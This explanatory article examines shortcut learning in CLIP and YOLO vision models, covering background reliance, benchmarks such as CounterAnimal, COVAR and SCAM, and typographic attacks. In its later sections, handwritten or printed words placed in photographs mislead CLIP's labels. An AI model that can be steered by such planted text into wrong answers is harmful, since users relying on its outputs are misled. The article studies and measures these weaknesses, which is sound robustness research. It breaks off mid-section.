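# Shortcut learning and spurious correlations in CLIP and YOLO vision models

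## What is a shortcut, and how do CLIP and YOLO reach their answers?

CLIP and YOLO are families of computer vision models, neural networks that take images as input. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well an image fits a piece of text, and people use it to search, sort and label pictures. YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which dates from 2015, finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each and names it. Both learn from examples, and nobody tells them which part of a picture matters. A model may therefore learn to identify cows by the grass under them, and fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

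A model shows *attribute reliance* when its score for a target changes because an attribute of the image changed but the target did not. If the score for "cow" drops when someone pastes the cow onto sand, the model relies on the background. A *spurious correlation* is a link between an attribute and a label, such as grass and cows, that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses a spurious correlation, works on ordinary test data and fails when the correlation no longer holds. *Core features* are visual properties of the target itself, such as the shape of a bird. *Context* is everything in the image outside the target, including the background, other objects and the type of scene.

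In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures equally well: shape, location and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller). Nothing in the data shows which rule was intended, and all three would also fit a test set from the same source. Similarly, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that if most cars in the data are on a highway, ordinary training does nothing to stop a model from using only the highway. They also note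 that people define the task, so water is context when the task is naming birds but a core feature when it is mapping wetlands.

The early results concern classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or on similar data. Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona published the best-known result on backgrounds in 2018, which *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) cites for the finding that the same object gets different predictions in different environments. *ContextShift* (2026) describes a later result by Xiao and colleagues, who showed that models can classify images from the background alone. Other work found a strong dependence on texture. A standard network, for example, labelled a cat with elephant skin an elephant. Texture does belong to the object, but the network treated this one property as the whole definition. Geirhos and colleagues grouped these cases with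 others from outside object recognition, including a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the X-ray, and did poorly on scans from new hospitals. CLIP followed a year later, trained on web-scale data that many hoped would remove such shortcuts.

### A worked example and worst-group accuracy

Suppose a hypothetical test set has 500 waterbirds and 500 landbirds, with 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. One model uses only the background, so it labels every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird. A second model uses only the bird's shape and is right 90% of the time on either background.

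| Test images | Number | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Landbirds on land | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| All images | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| All images, with each kind of bird split evenly between water and land | 1,000 | 50% | 90% |

The background rule has the higher average accuracy, but only while birds and backgrounds remain linked. Once they are independent, the rule does no better than random guessing. Such a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a *distribution shift*.

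*Worst-group accuracy* exposes the problem without waiting for the shift. One splits the test set into every combination of label and attribute and reports the accuracy of the worst combination. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, write it as

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

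where $D_g$ is the set of test images in group $g$ and the bracket counts 1 for each right answer. The background rule scores 0% here and the shape rule 90%. The measure has practical limits. Someone must have labelled the attribute, so it cannot reveal a reliance that nobody thought of. It also depends on the smallest groups, and with 25 images in a group, a single photograph moves the result by four points.

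### Reliance on context is not always an error

A blurred shape on a road is more likely to be a car than a boat, so a model that ignored the road would discard good evidence. YOLO has used such context from the start. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) reported that YOLO mistook background for objects less than half as often as Fast R-CNN, a leading detector of the time, and attributed Fast R-CNN's errors to its narrower view of the context. People use context too. Geirhos and colleagues note that humans react faster when an object appears where they expect it, though missing context affects them much less than it affects networks. Relying on context becomes a shortcut when the model's answer fails along with the correlation, which may rarely happen with a camera fixed above a harbour.

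A *performance disparity*, a difference in error rate between groups, also does not prove reliance on the group attribute. A detector that misses more children than adults might be using some visual sign of age, but children also fill fewer pixels, and small objects are harder to detect whatever their age. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that under a common YOLO training method, the smallest objects could fall between the network's candidate positions and contribute no training signal. A detector with that defect would miss distant children without using apparent age. Establishing reliance requires an *intervention*, which means changing the attribute while holding the target fixed. A model can also depend entirely on the background and show no disparity if the test set contains no image that breaks the correlation.

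### How CLIP matches images to text

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and its text encoder turns a caption into an embedding with the same number of entries. The model scales both embeddings to length 1, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

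Training works on batches of $N$ pairs, with $N$ = 32,768 in the original. Each batch yields $N^2$ possible pairings, of which $N$ are real. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, the contrastive loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right text for image $i$ among all the texts in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for text $i$. The temperature $\tau$, which the model also learns, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. No term in the formula refers to objects, so any property of an image that helps to single out its caption lowers the loss. For example, if images with the word "duck" in the caption usually show a pond, the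 model can use the pond to match them to their captions.

SigLIP, a later variant from Google, classifies each image-text pair in the batch separately as a match or not by applying a sigmoid function to the pair's scaled similarity. Unlike CLIP's loss, SigLIP's therefore has no sum over the other texts in the denominator, so the probability that a text matches an image does not depend on the other texts' scores.

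*Zero-shot classification* applies the trained model to a new task without further training. The user writes one text per class, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird", and the model picks the class whose text embedding is closest to the image's. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. Radford and colleagues capped the scaling factor $1/\tau$ at 100. At that cap, similarities of 0.28 and 0.25 become scores of 28 and 25, which give probabilities of about 95% and 5%. A background that changes one similarity by a few hundredths can therefore reverse a confident answer.

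The wording of the texts also matters. ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Replacing bare class names with "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. A zero-shot test always measures a model together with a set of texts, and the model may rely on a shortcut more under one wording than another.

### How YOLO finds objects

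Detectors before YOLO typically ran a classifier over many windows or proposed regions of an image. Redmon and colleagues replaced this with one pass of a single network over the whole image. Their first version divided the image into a 7-by-7 grid, and each cell predicted two boxes, a confidence for each box and a probability for each of 20 classes. Current versions still use a single pass but arrange the predictions differently. By default, YOLO26, the latest release, outputs four box coordinates and one score per class at each of 8,400 positions.

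Most of those candidates are worthless, so a *confidence threshold* removes every box whose score is too low. Ultralytics, the company that develops YOLO26, sets it at 0.25 in its online demonstration. The threshold makes the effect of context abrupt. If a new background lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.90 to 0.80, the user still gets the box, but the same drop from 0.30 to 0.20 turns a detection into a false negative. The *miss rate* is the share of real objects that a detector fails to report.

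Several of the surviving boxes may surround the same object. To find duplicates, the software computes the *intersection over union* (IoU) of two boxes, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Two squares of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by half its width, share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, so their IoU is one third. Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold. YOLO26 still does this by default, but it also has a second, slightly less accurate output that doesn't need this step.

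A detection counts as correct if it names the right class and its box overlaps a real, not yet matched object by at least a chosen IoU, often 0.5. *Average precision* (AP) is based on a ranking of all detections by score, highest first. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose an image set has two real objects and the detector gives three detections, ranked right, wrong, right. Precision is 1 when the first object is found and 2/3 when the second is, so AP is about 0.83. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes with 80 object classes, AP is usually averaged over the classes and over IoU levels from 0.50 to 0.95. Jocher and colleagues report 40.9 to 57.5, out of 100, for the five sizes of YOLO26. AP summarizes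 performance across all score thresholds, but a detector in use runs at only one, so a model can have a high AP and still have a high miss rate at that threshold.

YOLO computes each box and its class scores together, from features that cover a much larger area than the box, so the scores can depend on pixels outside it. In the 2015 version, the final layers connected every output to the entire image. Newer versions stack convolutions, small filters that each combine a patch of the layer below, commonly 3 by 3. After five such layers, each halving the resolution, one position at the top depends on 63 by 63 pixels of the original image, and two more layers at that resolution widen this to 191 by 191. A pedestrian of 40 by 80 pixels fills less than a tenth of that larger area. Real networks are deeper still, and they also feed their coarse, wide features into the finer maps used to detect small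 objects. Pixels near the centre usually have more influence, and access to the surroundings does not prove that the network uses them. CLIP has no boxes and represents the whole picture with a single embedding.

### Models in use in late 2026

"CLIP" now refers more to a method than to a single model. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public models of this type from 16 families, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. These include OpenAI's original models, Google's SigLIP and SigLIP2, and MobileCLIP2, a family of compact models. Ultralytics released YOLO26 in January 2026 and recommends it for new projects, with YOLO11 as the mature alternative for production. It has announced YOLO27 but not released it. The company still supports YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, so findings about those versions remain relevant to systems in use. It says its YOLO models are used more than 4.6 billion times a day,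 in a press release carried by IT Business Net, *Ultralytics Launches Its Own Vision-Language Models* (2026).

The two families have also begun to merge. YOLOE-26, a version of YOLO26 that detects objects the user describes in words, takes its text encoder from MobileCLIP2. Such a detector could in principle pick up associations from CLIP-type training as well as from its own.

### Three standard test sets

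The Waterbirds dataset tests whether a model relies on the background. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water or land. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, as in the invented example above. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both. Pasting the birds allows close control over the background, but the pictures can look unnatural, which may also cause a model to make mistakes.

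CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell blonde hair from other hair, and the spurious attribute is gender, so hair and gender together give four groups. Blonde men are the rarest group, and models are usually least accurate on them. The dataset has no pairs of photographs that differ only in gender, so part of this disparity could come from hair that is shorter or harder to label.

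UrbanCars has two spurious attributes, the background and a second object. Each image is a composite of an urban or country type of car, an urban or rural background, and an object that fits one of the two settings, such as a traffic light or a cow. This gives eight groups, and the hardest are those in which neither the background nor the object matches the car type. When Sarridis and colleagues ran CLIP-type models on UrbanCars, they used names such as "sedan" and "pickup" in the class texts instead of "urban" and "country", because a text about an urban car could match the street behind the car. Zero-shot models never train on images from any of these three sets, so a background or gender effect in their answers must come from what they learned beforehand.

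## Does CLIP recognise the object or its background?

CLIP uses both the object and its background. In ordinary photographs the object usually matters more, but changing the background alone can make CLIP choose the wrong name. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, because the main test on natural photographs changes more than the background.

### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test set called CounterAnimal to test for reliance on the background in natural photographs instead of composites like those in Waterbirds. They also designed it specifically for CLIP, because earlier test sets were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models, and CLIP's good results on them could mean that it had learned other shortcuts.

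Wang and colleagues downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal they searched for on iNaturalist, a website where people share photographs of wildlife. They removed photographs with wrong labels, damaged pixels, several kinds of animal or a mostly hidden animal. They then sorted the rest by hand into 14 types of background, such as water, snow, grass and sky.

Wang and colleagues used one CLIP model to choose which backgrounds to compare. The model was a ViT-B/32, a transformer that cuts each image into patches 32 pixels wide, trained on LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million image-text pairs. It classified every photograph by choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 class names. For each animal, the photographs with the background that gave the highest accuracy formed the "easy" group, and those with the background that gave the lowest formed the "hard" group. Wang and colleagues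 kept the animals for which accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between the two groups. The final set has 45 animal classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

| Animal | Easy background | Hard background | Model that chose the groups | OpenAI's CLIP of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | Grass | 97.62% → 70.91% | 100.00% → 93.64% |
| Black swan | Water | Earth | 93.63% → 68.87% | 96.57% → 83.96% |
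| Flamingo | Water | Sky | 79.70% → 55.45% | 63.45% → 16.83% |
| Vulture | Sky | Tree | 87.76% → 41.84% | 61.22% → 38.78% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | Hand | 56.92% → 17.02% | 56.92% → 25.53% |

Averaged over the 45 classes, the accuracy of the model used to choose the groups fell from 67.13% on the easy photographs to 36.95% on the hard ones, a drop of 30.18 points. Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard photographs, but usually by less. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 dropped by 23.51 points, its ViT-B/16 (with patches 16 pixels wide) by 16.52 and its larger ViT-L/14 by 15.10. The smallest drop among the CLIP models was 6.56 points, for a large model trained on filtered data.

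Some of the original 30-point drop is an artefact of the selection. For a few animals, the effect reverses in other models. A ViT-B/16 trained on the same data, for example, was 9 points more accurate on beavers in the hard group than in the easy one. When Wang and colleagues averaged 80 text phrasings per class instead of using one, the drop for the model used for the selection shrank to 23.46 points. They concluded that their procedure had overfitted mainly to the single phrasing.

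They also checked whether the easy backgrounds are the common ones on the web. For each animal, they looked at the 100 closest matches in LAION-5B, a larger collection of the same type, and counted the backgrounds in the usable photographs. Polar bears appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once. They found the easy background more often for 36 of 44 animals. This fits the idea that CLIP learned these backgrounds from its training data, although some counts are tiny (one flamingo on water, none against the sky) and arctic foxes appeared slightly more often on grass than on snow.

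### Are ImageNet-trained models more robust?

Models trained on ImageNet had smaller drops on CounterAnimal than comparable CLIP models, and Wang and colleagues described them as more robust to the spurious features in the set. Their higher overall accuracy does not fully explain this. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 both got about 85% of the easy photographs right, but the CLIP model dropped by 15 points and the ImageNet model by 10.

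However, the way CounterAnimal was built favours ImageNet models in this comparison. It uses the backgrounds on which one CLIP model did worst, and other CLIP models probably share many of that model's weaknesses.

In the paper's appendix, Wang and colleagues tested this objection directly by repeating the whole selection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of CLIP. The ranking reversed on the resulting dataset, CounterAnimal-I. The table gives the drop from easy to hard, in percentage points, for OpenAI's CLIP models and for ImageNet-trained models with the same type of network.

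| Network | CLIP, groups chosen by CLIP | ImageNet, groups chosen by CLIP | CLIP, groups chosen by ImageNet model | ImageNet, groups chosen by ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.32 | 15.37 | 18.34 | 27.74 |
| ResNet-101 | 19.12 | 13.57 | 20.97 | 22.90 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16.52 | 9.99 | 17.10 | 18.42 |
| ViT-B/32 | 23.51 | 15.48 | 19.84 | 22.85 |

Wang and colleagues read the reversal as evidence that the two families have learned different spurious features, which is why CLIP needs its own test set. That seems right, but it also means that CounterAnimal can't be used to determine which family is more robust in general. The average drop for these four ImageNet models rose from 13.6 to 23.0 points when an ImageNet model was used to select the photographs, while the drop for the four CLIP models hardly changed, from 20.6 to 19.1. The selection therefore doesn't fully explain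 CLIP's difficulty with the hard photographs, though this doesn't establish that the background causes it.

### What else changes with the background

In natural photographs, the background often changes along with the animal's appearance. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, and a vulture in a tree has folded its wings. Ptarmigans and arctic foxes are white in winter and brown or grey in summer, so photographs on grass mostly show them in their summer colours. Sea lions were easy for the models to recognise on sand but hard in water, where much of the body is hidden. All the models were tested on the same photographs, so the failure of many models doesn't rule out the animal's appearance as the cause.

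Chance also makes the figures for single animals less reliable. An average class has about 160 easy and 130 hard photographs, and with groups of that size, a gap of 5 points can easily arise by chance. But chance can't explain an average drop of 15 or 20 points over 45 classes.

Class names are another possible cause of these drops. The selecting model's largest drop was for water snakes, from 68.87% in water to 1.23% on the ground, and OpenAI's ViT-B/32 fell from 72.85% to 8.59%. The class text contains the word "water", so the pond in the image may match the text. The model would still be relying on the background, but different class text might remove much of that reliance.

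Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested more directly how much of the gap between the easy and hard photographs comes from the background, by removing it. A segmentation model divided each photograph into objects. For each object, the researchers replaced everything else with grey, cropped the picture to the object and enlarged it. They then kept the crop for which CLIP gave the correct class the highest probability. If the background caused the whole gap, removing it should close the gap.

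For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the gap shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. For two other CLIP models, trained on filtered data, it stayed at around 10 and 6 points. Rubinstein and colleagues concluded that the background is a factor but might not be the main reason the hard photographs are harder.

Picking the best version requires knowing the right answer, which could inflate accuracy, but this probably matters little because a selection rule that didn't use the answer left a similar gap of 8.8 points. The cropping is a bigger concern because it also makes small animals larger, so some of the 6.5-point improvement may come from size instead of the missing background.

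The same method gives clearer results on artificial images, where the object's appearance doesn't depend on the scene. On Waterbirds, removing the background with exact masks raised the ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 83.6% to 96.7%. On ImageNet-D, which contains computer-generated pictures of objects in odd places, such as plates in a swimming pool, accuracy rose from 17.6% to 68.0%. So CLIP does rely on backgrounds, and heavily in some images, but it is unclear how much of the CounterAnimal gap this reliance explains. Some later work, such as *SwordBench* (2026), still presents the gap as showing that CLIP's predictions rest partly on the background.

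### Cluster-based Concept Importance

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, objected to CounterAnimal on different grounds. They argued that accuracy alone can't reveal which part of an image produced an answer. CLIP may name an animal correctly because of the water around it, or look at the right animal and confuse it with a similar one. To tell such cases apart, they developed Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), which works in four steps:

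1. The image encoder computes an embedding for each patch of the image. A ViT-B/16 has 14 by 14 patches. A standard clustering algorithm, K-means, sorts them into groups with similar embeddings, for example seven. One group might cover a bird and another the water.
2. In a transformer, patches pass information to each other and to a summary token, which becomes the image's embedding. The mechanism for this is called attention. CCI blocks all attention to the patches in one cluster, in every layer, so that they can't contribute to the summary.
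3. CCI computes the cosine similarity between the new image embedding and the class text. If the similarity was $s$ before and is $s_k$ with cluster $k$ blocked, the fall is $\Delta s_k = s - s_k$.
4. After repeating this for every cluster, CCI divides each fall by the sum of all of them:

$$w_k=\frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_j \Delta s_j}$$

The weights $w_k$ form a heat map of the image. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to the text "water ouzel" (a bird that lives along streams). Blocking the water lowers the similarity to 0.24, blocking the bird lowers it to 0.28, and blocking any other cluster has no effect. The decreases are 0.06 and 0.02, so the water gets a weight of 75% and the bird 25%.

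To check the heat maps, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels with noise, a few at a time. If those pixels matter, accuracy should fall quickly and the area under the accuracy curve should be small. On ImageNet, the area was 0.181 for CCI and 0.246 for the next-best method.

They then applied CCI to the mistakes of a CLIP ViT-B/16 model. They used a segmentation tool to mark the foreground objects in each photograph, and counted an error as background-driven if the heat map for CLIP's wrong answer overlapped mainly with the background. For the remaining errors, they used the language model GPT-4o to judge whether the wrong class looks like the right one, as a chimpanzee looks like a siamang (a black gibbon).

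CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs in CounterAnimal and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% in the easy set and 7.26% in the hard set, while confusions between similar-looking classes made up 60.4% overall. These must be percentages of the errors, because CLIP got fewer than half of the photographs wrong. Background-driven errors therefore affected about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, so by this measure the background explains only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the two sets.

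That is probably an underestimate, because CCI explains the score of one class, while a classification depends on the difference between two scores. Suppose a ptarmigan stands on grass. The bird contributes 0.22 to the similarity with "ptarmigan" and 0.21 to the similarity with "prairie chicken", a related grassland bird. The grass adds 0.01 to the first and 0.03 to the second, so "prairie chicken" wins by 0.24 to 0.23. Since the bird supplied seven eighths of the winning score, the method would attribute the error to the foreground and count it as a confusion between similar species, even though CLIP would have classified the image correctly without the grass.

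Some of the data suggest that this happens. In CounterAnimal, CLIP recognises ptarmigans more easily on snow than on grass, and the reverse is true for prairie chickens. More generally, the right name is often a close runner-up. The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 fell by 16.52 points from easy to hard backgrounds when only its first answer counted, but by 6.53 when Wang and colleagues accepted the right name anywhere in its top five. Small contributions from the background could change the answer in many such close cases, but so could summer plumage or an unusual pose, and the drops alone can't separate these causes. Applying CCI to the difference between the right and wrong classes' scores would be a better test.

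### COVAR and generated backgrounds

Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR (short for "controlled variants"), a test set in which they controlled the background. It covers 33 ImageNet classes, including zebras, slugs, dishwashers and submarines. They started with 50 photographs of each class and used Emu2, an image-generating model, to redraw every photograph with 20 backgrounds, including a beach, a railway track, a desert and a living room. This produced 33,000 images.

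CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.78 points less accurate on these images than on the originals. The drop varied greatly by class. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. The drop also depended on the model. For barn spiders, it was around 20 points with the ViT-B/16 and around 80 with OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

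Background-driven errors explain only part of this drop, so it conflicts less than it first seems to with the finding that the background causes few errors. These errors did become more common, rising from 6.7% of all errors on CounterAnimal to 15.6% on COVAR's new backgrounds. But the ViT-B/16 misclassified 47.8% of the new images, so background-driven errors affected only about 7.5% of them. Even if none of these errors had occurred on the original images, they would explain less than a third of the 23.78-point drop.

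Some of the rest could come from close decisions that were settled by the background, as in the ptarmigan example, and some from the image editing. The researchers instructed Emu2 to "keep the foreground subject intact", but it may still have slightly changed an animal's markings, outline or size while redrawing the scene, or got the lighting wrong. Some combinations, such as a dishwasher in the ocean, look strange however well the model draws them. The 23.78-point difference is between edited and unedited images, so it includes the effect of all these changes. CounterAnimal uses natural, unedited photographs, as *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) notes, but nobody controlled what else changed with the background.

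Comparing edited images with each other removes part of this problem. Every COVAR background appears behind the same objects, so a model unaffected by the background would give roughly the same mix of answers for each. CLIP's answers varied with the background. On railway tracks, its most frequent answers included "bullet train" and "freight car", which are not among the 33 classes and are therefore always wrong. "Arabian camel" was common in the desert, and "bullfrog" in swamps. Emu2 may sometimes have generated an actual train on the tracks, but otherwise these patterns are good evidence that the scene changes CLIP's answers.

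Agarwal and colleagues made further versions of the images by flipping them, showing the object from another angle or shrinking the object within a larger scene. The results below are for OpenAI's ViT-B/16.

| COVAR images | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Similar-class share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2% | 15.6% | 43.7% |
| Also flipped left to right | 52.3% | 13.8% | 48.2% |
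| Also upside down | 35.2% | 14.2% | 37.9% |
| Also seen from another angle | 26.1% | 16.8% | 31.3% |
| Also smaller in the scene | 25.0% | 33.9% | 23.7% |

Changing the viewing angle and shrinking the object lowered accuracy by about the same amount, but only shrinking the object made background-driven errors much more common, to about a quarter of all images. In one example, CLIP recognised an elephant on a railway track but labelled it a freight car when the elephant was made smaller. CLIP will therefore rely less on the background in photographs where an animal fills the frame than in footage from a distant camera. Generated material may contribute to the errors here too, because another image model had to paint the extra scenery around each shrunken object.

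### Colour and texture

The background can mislead CLIP, but CLIP may also depend too much on one property of the object, such as its colour or surface texture. There are few controlled tests of this, and most of them measure whether CLIP can name a colour rather than whether it needs the colour to recognise the object.

CLIP can recognise unusual colours. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) tested whether CLIP could name the colour of vegetables shown in unusual colours. It was right 80% of the time when the picture contained one vegetable, and less often when it contained two.

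CLIP can also assign the background's colour to the object. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) generated 440,000 pictures of a simple shape on a plain background and had CLIP match them to texts of the form "The color of the object is red". When both the shape and the background had a colour other than black, white or grey, CLIP gave the shape's colour 83% of the time. But when the shape was black, white or grey and the background was not, it gave the background's colour 99.8% of the time. A search for "a red car" could therefore return a grey car in front of a red wall, although the pictures tested were very different from real photographs.

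*Grad-ECLIP* (2025) used heat maps to test how well CLIP finds an object from a single word. Colour words worked best, followed by words for shape and material, and words for size and location worked worst. This suggests that CLIP encodes colour well, but it may not use colour to decide what an object is.

Evidence on texture is even more limited. The usual test combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that such tests show which cue a model follows when the two conflict, but not how much it relies on each in an ordinary picture. A network that labels the image "elephant" may still have represented the cat's shape.

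Line drawings offer a rough check because they remove colour, most texture and usually the background. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that a CLIP ResNet-50 scored 55.31% on ImageNet photographs and 31.58% on ImageNet-Sketch, which has sketches of the same 1,000 classes. Random guessing would score 0.1%. CLIP can thus recognise many objects from little more than their outlines and inner lines, but it does much worse without the other cues.

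## Why can written words change what CLIP sees?

CLIP learns to read text in images during training. If someone puts a note with the word "taxi" next to a clock, many CLIP models label the picture a taxi. Reliance on written words is easier to demonstrate than reliance on the background, because researchers can add or cover a word in a photograph without changing the object's pose, colouring or size.

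### How captions teach CLIP to read

Suppose a training batch contains photographs of several paperback books, and each caption gives the book's title. The books look alike, so the printed title is the best evidence of which caption goes with which picture. An image encoder that responds differently to different titles will therefore have a lower loss. The same is true of posters, packaging, shop signs and screenshots. Distinguishing written words helps much less to lower the loss when a network is trained on ImageNet, because the labels come from a fixed list of categories and seldom depend on what is written in the picture.

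Alec Radford, who developed CLIP at OpenAI, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) then found individual neurons that responded to a subject in several forms. One responded to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another responded to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". If the same neuron responds to an object and to its name, writing the name on something else can have much the same effect as showing the object.

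Goh and colleagues put wrong handwritten labels on household objects, which often changed the class CLIP predicted. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* shows the best-known case, an apple that CLIP labelled an iPod because of a handwritten note.

Goh and colleagues also overlaid short texts on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing about 8% of the pixels. A linear classifier using CLIP's image features then labeled 95.4% of the pictures as waste containers when the text was "trash", 62.2% as great white sharks when it was "shark", and 46.5% as Siamese cats when it was "meow". "Meow" is not part of the class name, so the effect depends on a word's associations and not only on matching spellings. These rates are higher than a random word would produce because the researchers had searched for texts that worked well.

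### Why reading competes with recognising objects

CLIP represents the whole picture with one embedding, so adding the word "taxi" to a picture of a clock moves that embedding closer to texts about taxis and usually further from texts about clocks. As with backgrounds, a shift of a few hundredths in cosine similarity can change CLIP's answer.

The user wants the name of the object, but "a photo of a taxi" could also be a reasonable caption for a picture that has "taxi" written in it.

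### The SCAM benchmark

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this problem is. Nine people photographed objects at home, in shops and on the street, placing each object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The dataset has 1,162 photographs, covering 660 objects and 206 words. For each photograph, the researchers made a clean version by painting over the writing in the colour of the note, and a synthetic version by adding the same word back in a computer font. The three versions differ only in the writing, so a change in a model's answer is direct evidence that the model relies on text.

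They tested 99 CLIP-type models, which had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. Accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower with handwriting than on the clean photographs, and 36 points lower with the computer font. The results varied widely between models:

| Model | Training data | No writing | Handwriting | Computer font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
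| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 96.5% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI (Google) | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp, 13 billion examples | 98.9% | 79.3% | 64.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp, 128 million examples | 89.8% | 90.6% | 90.6% |

OpenAI's ViT-L/14 chose the written word over the object in about 60% of the handwritten cases. Model size had no consistent effect, but larger notes misled the models more often.

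The last two rows suggest that CLIP learns to read later than it learns to recognise common objects. The two networks have the same design, but the one with about 100 times less training was right on 90% of the photographs and was not misled by the writing. Thirteen of the 99 models had no more training than this, and handwriting lowered their accuracy by at most one point. The average drop for the other 86 is about 30 points, which is a better estimate for the models people use.

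Training data also matters. Among ViT-B/16 models trained on about a billion examples each, accuracy on images with handwriting was 88.7% for unfiltered web data but 71.2% for data filtered to keep the image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as good matches. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that this filtering passes CLIP's weakness on to the models trained on the data. A likely reason is that CLIP gives high scores to images that show the caption's words, so the filtered data contain more of them.

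Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic text, set in a computer font, is a reliable substitute for handwriting. Among models with at least 90% accuracy on the clean photographs, 95% of the pictures misclassified with handwriting were also misclassified with synthetic text. But synthetic text caused errors on 43% of the pictures and handwriting on only 31%, so tests with synthetic text overstate the effect of a handwritten note.

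The two-way choice also makes SCAM a hard test, because the written word is always one of the two answers. In an application that sorts pictures into ten kinds of furniture, a note reading "taxi" would probably matter much less.

The network still holds information about the object when CLIP gives the wrong answer. LLaVA, a family of chatbots that accept images, uses a version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 as its image encoder. That version scored 33.9% on the handwritten photographs by itself, while LLaVA models with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters scored 58.4% and 84.9%, respectively. LLaVA receives the embeddings of the separate patches, so its language model can still use information about the object when CLIP's single embedding favours the word.

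### Locating the heads that carry text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of CLIP that bring written words into the image embedding. They printed a wrong class name at a random place on each picture in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At every layer, they trained two linear probes, simple classifiers that use only the summary token's values at that layer. One predicted the object and the other predicted the printed word.

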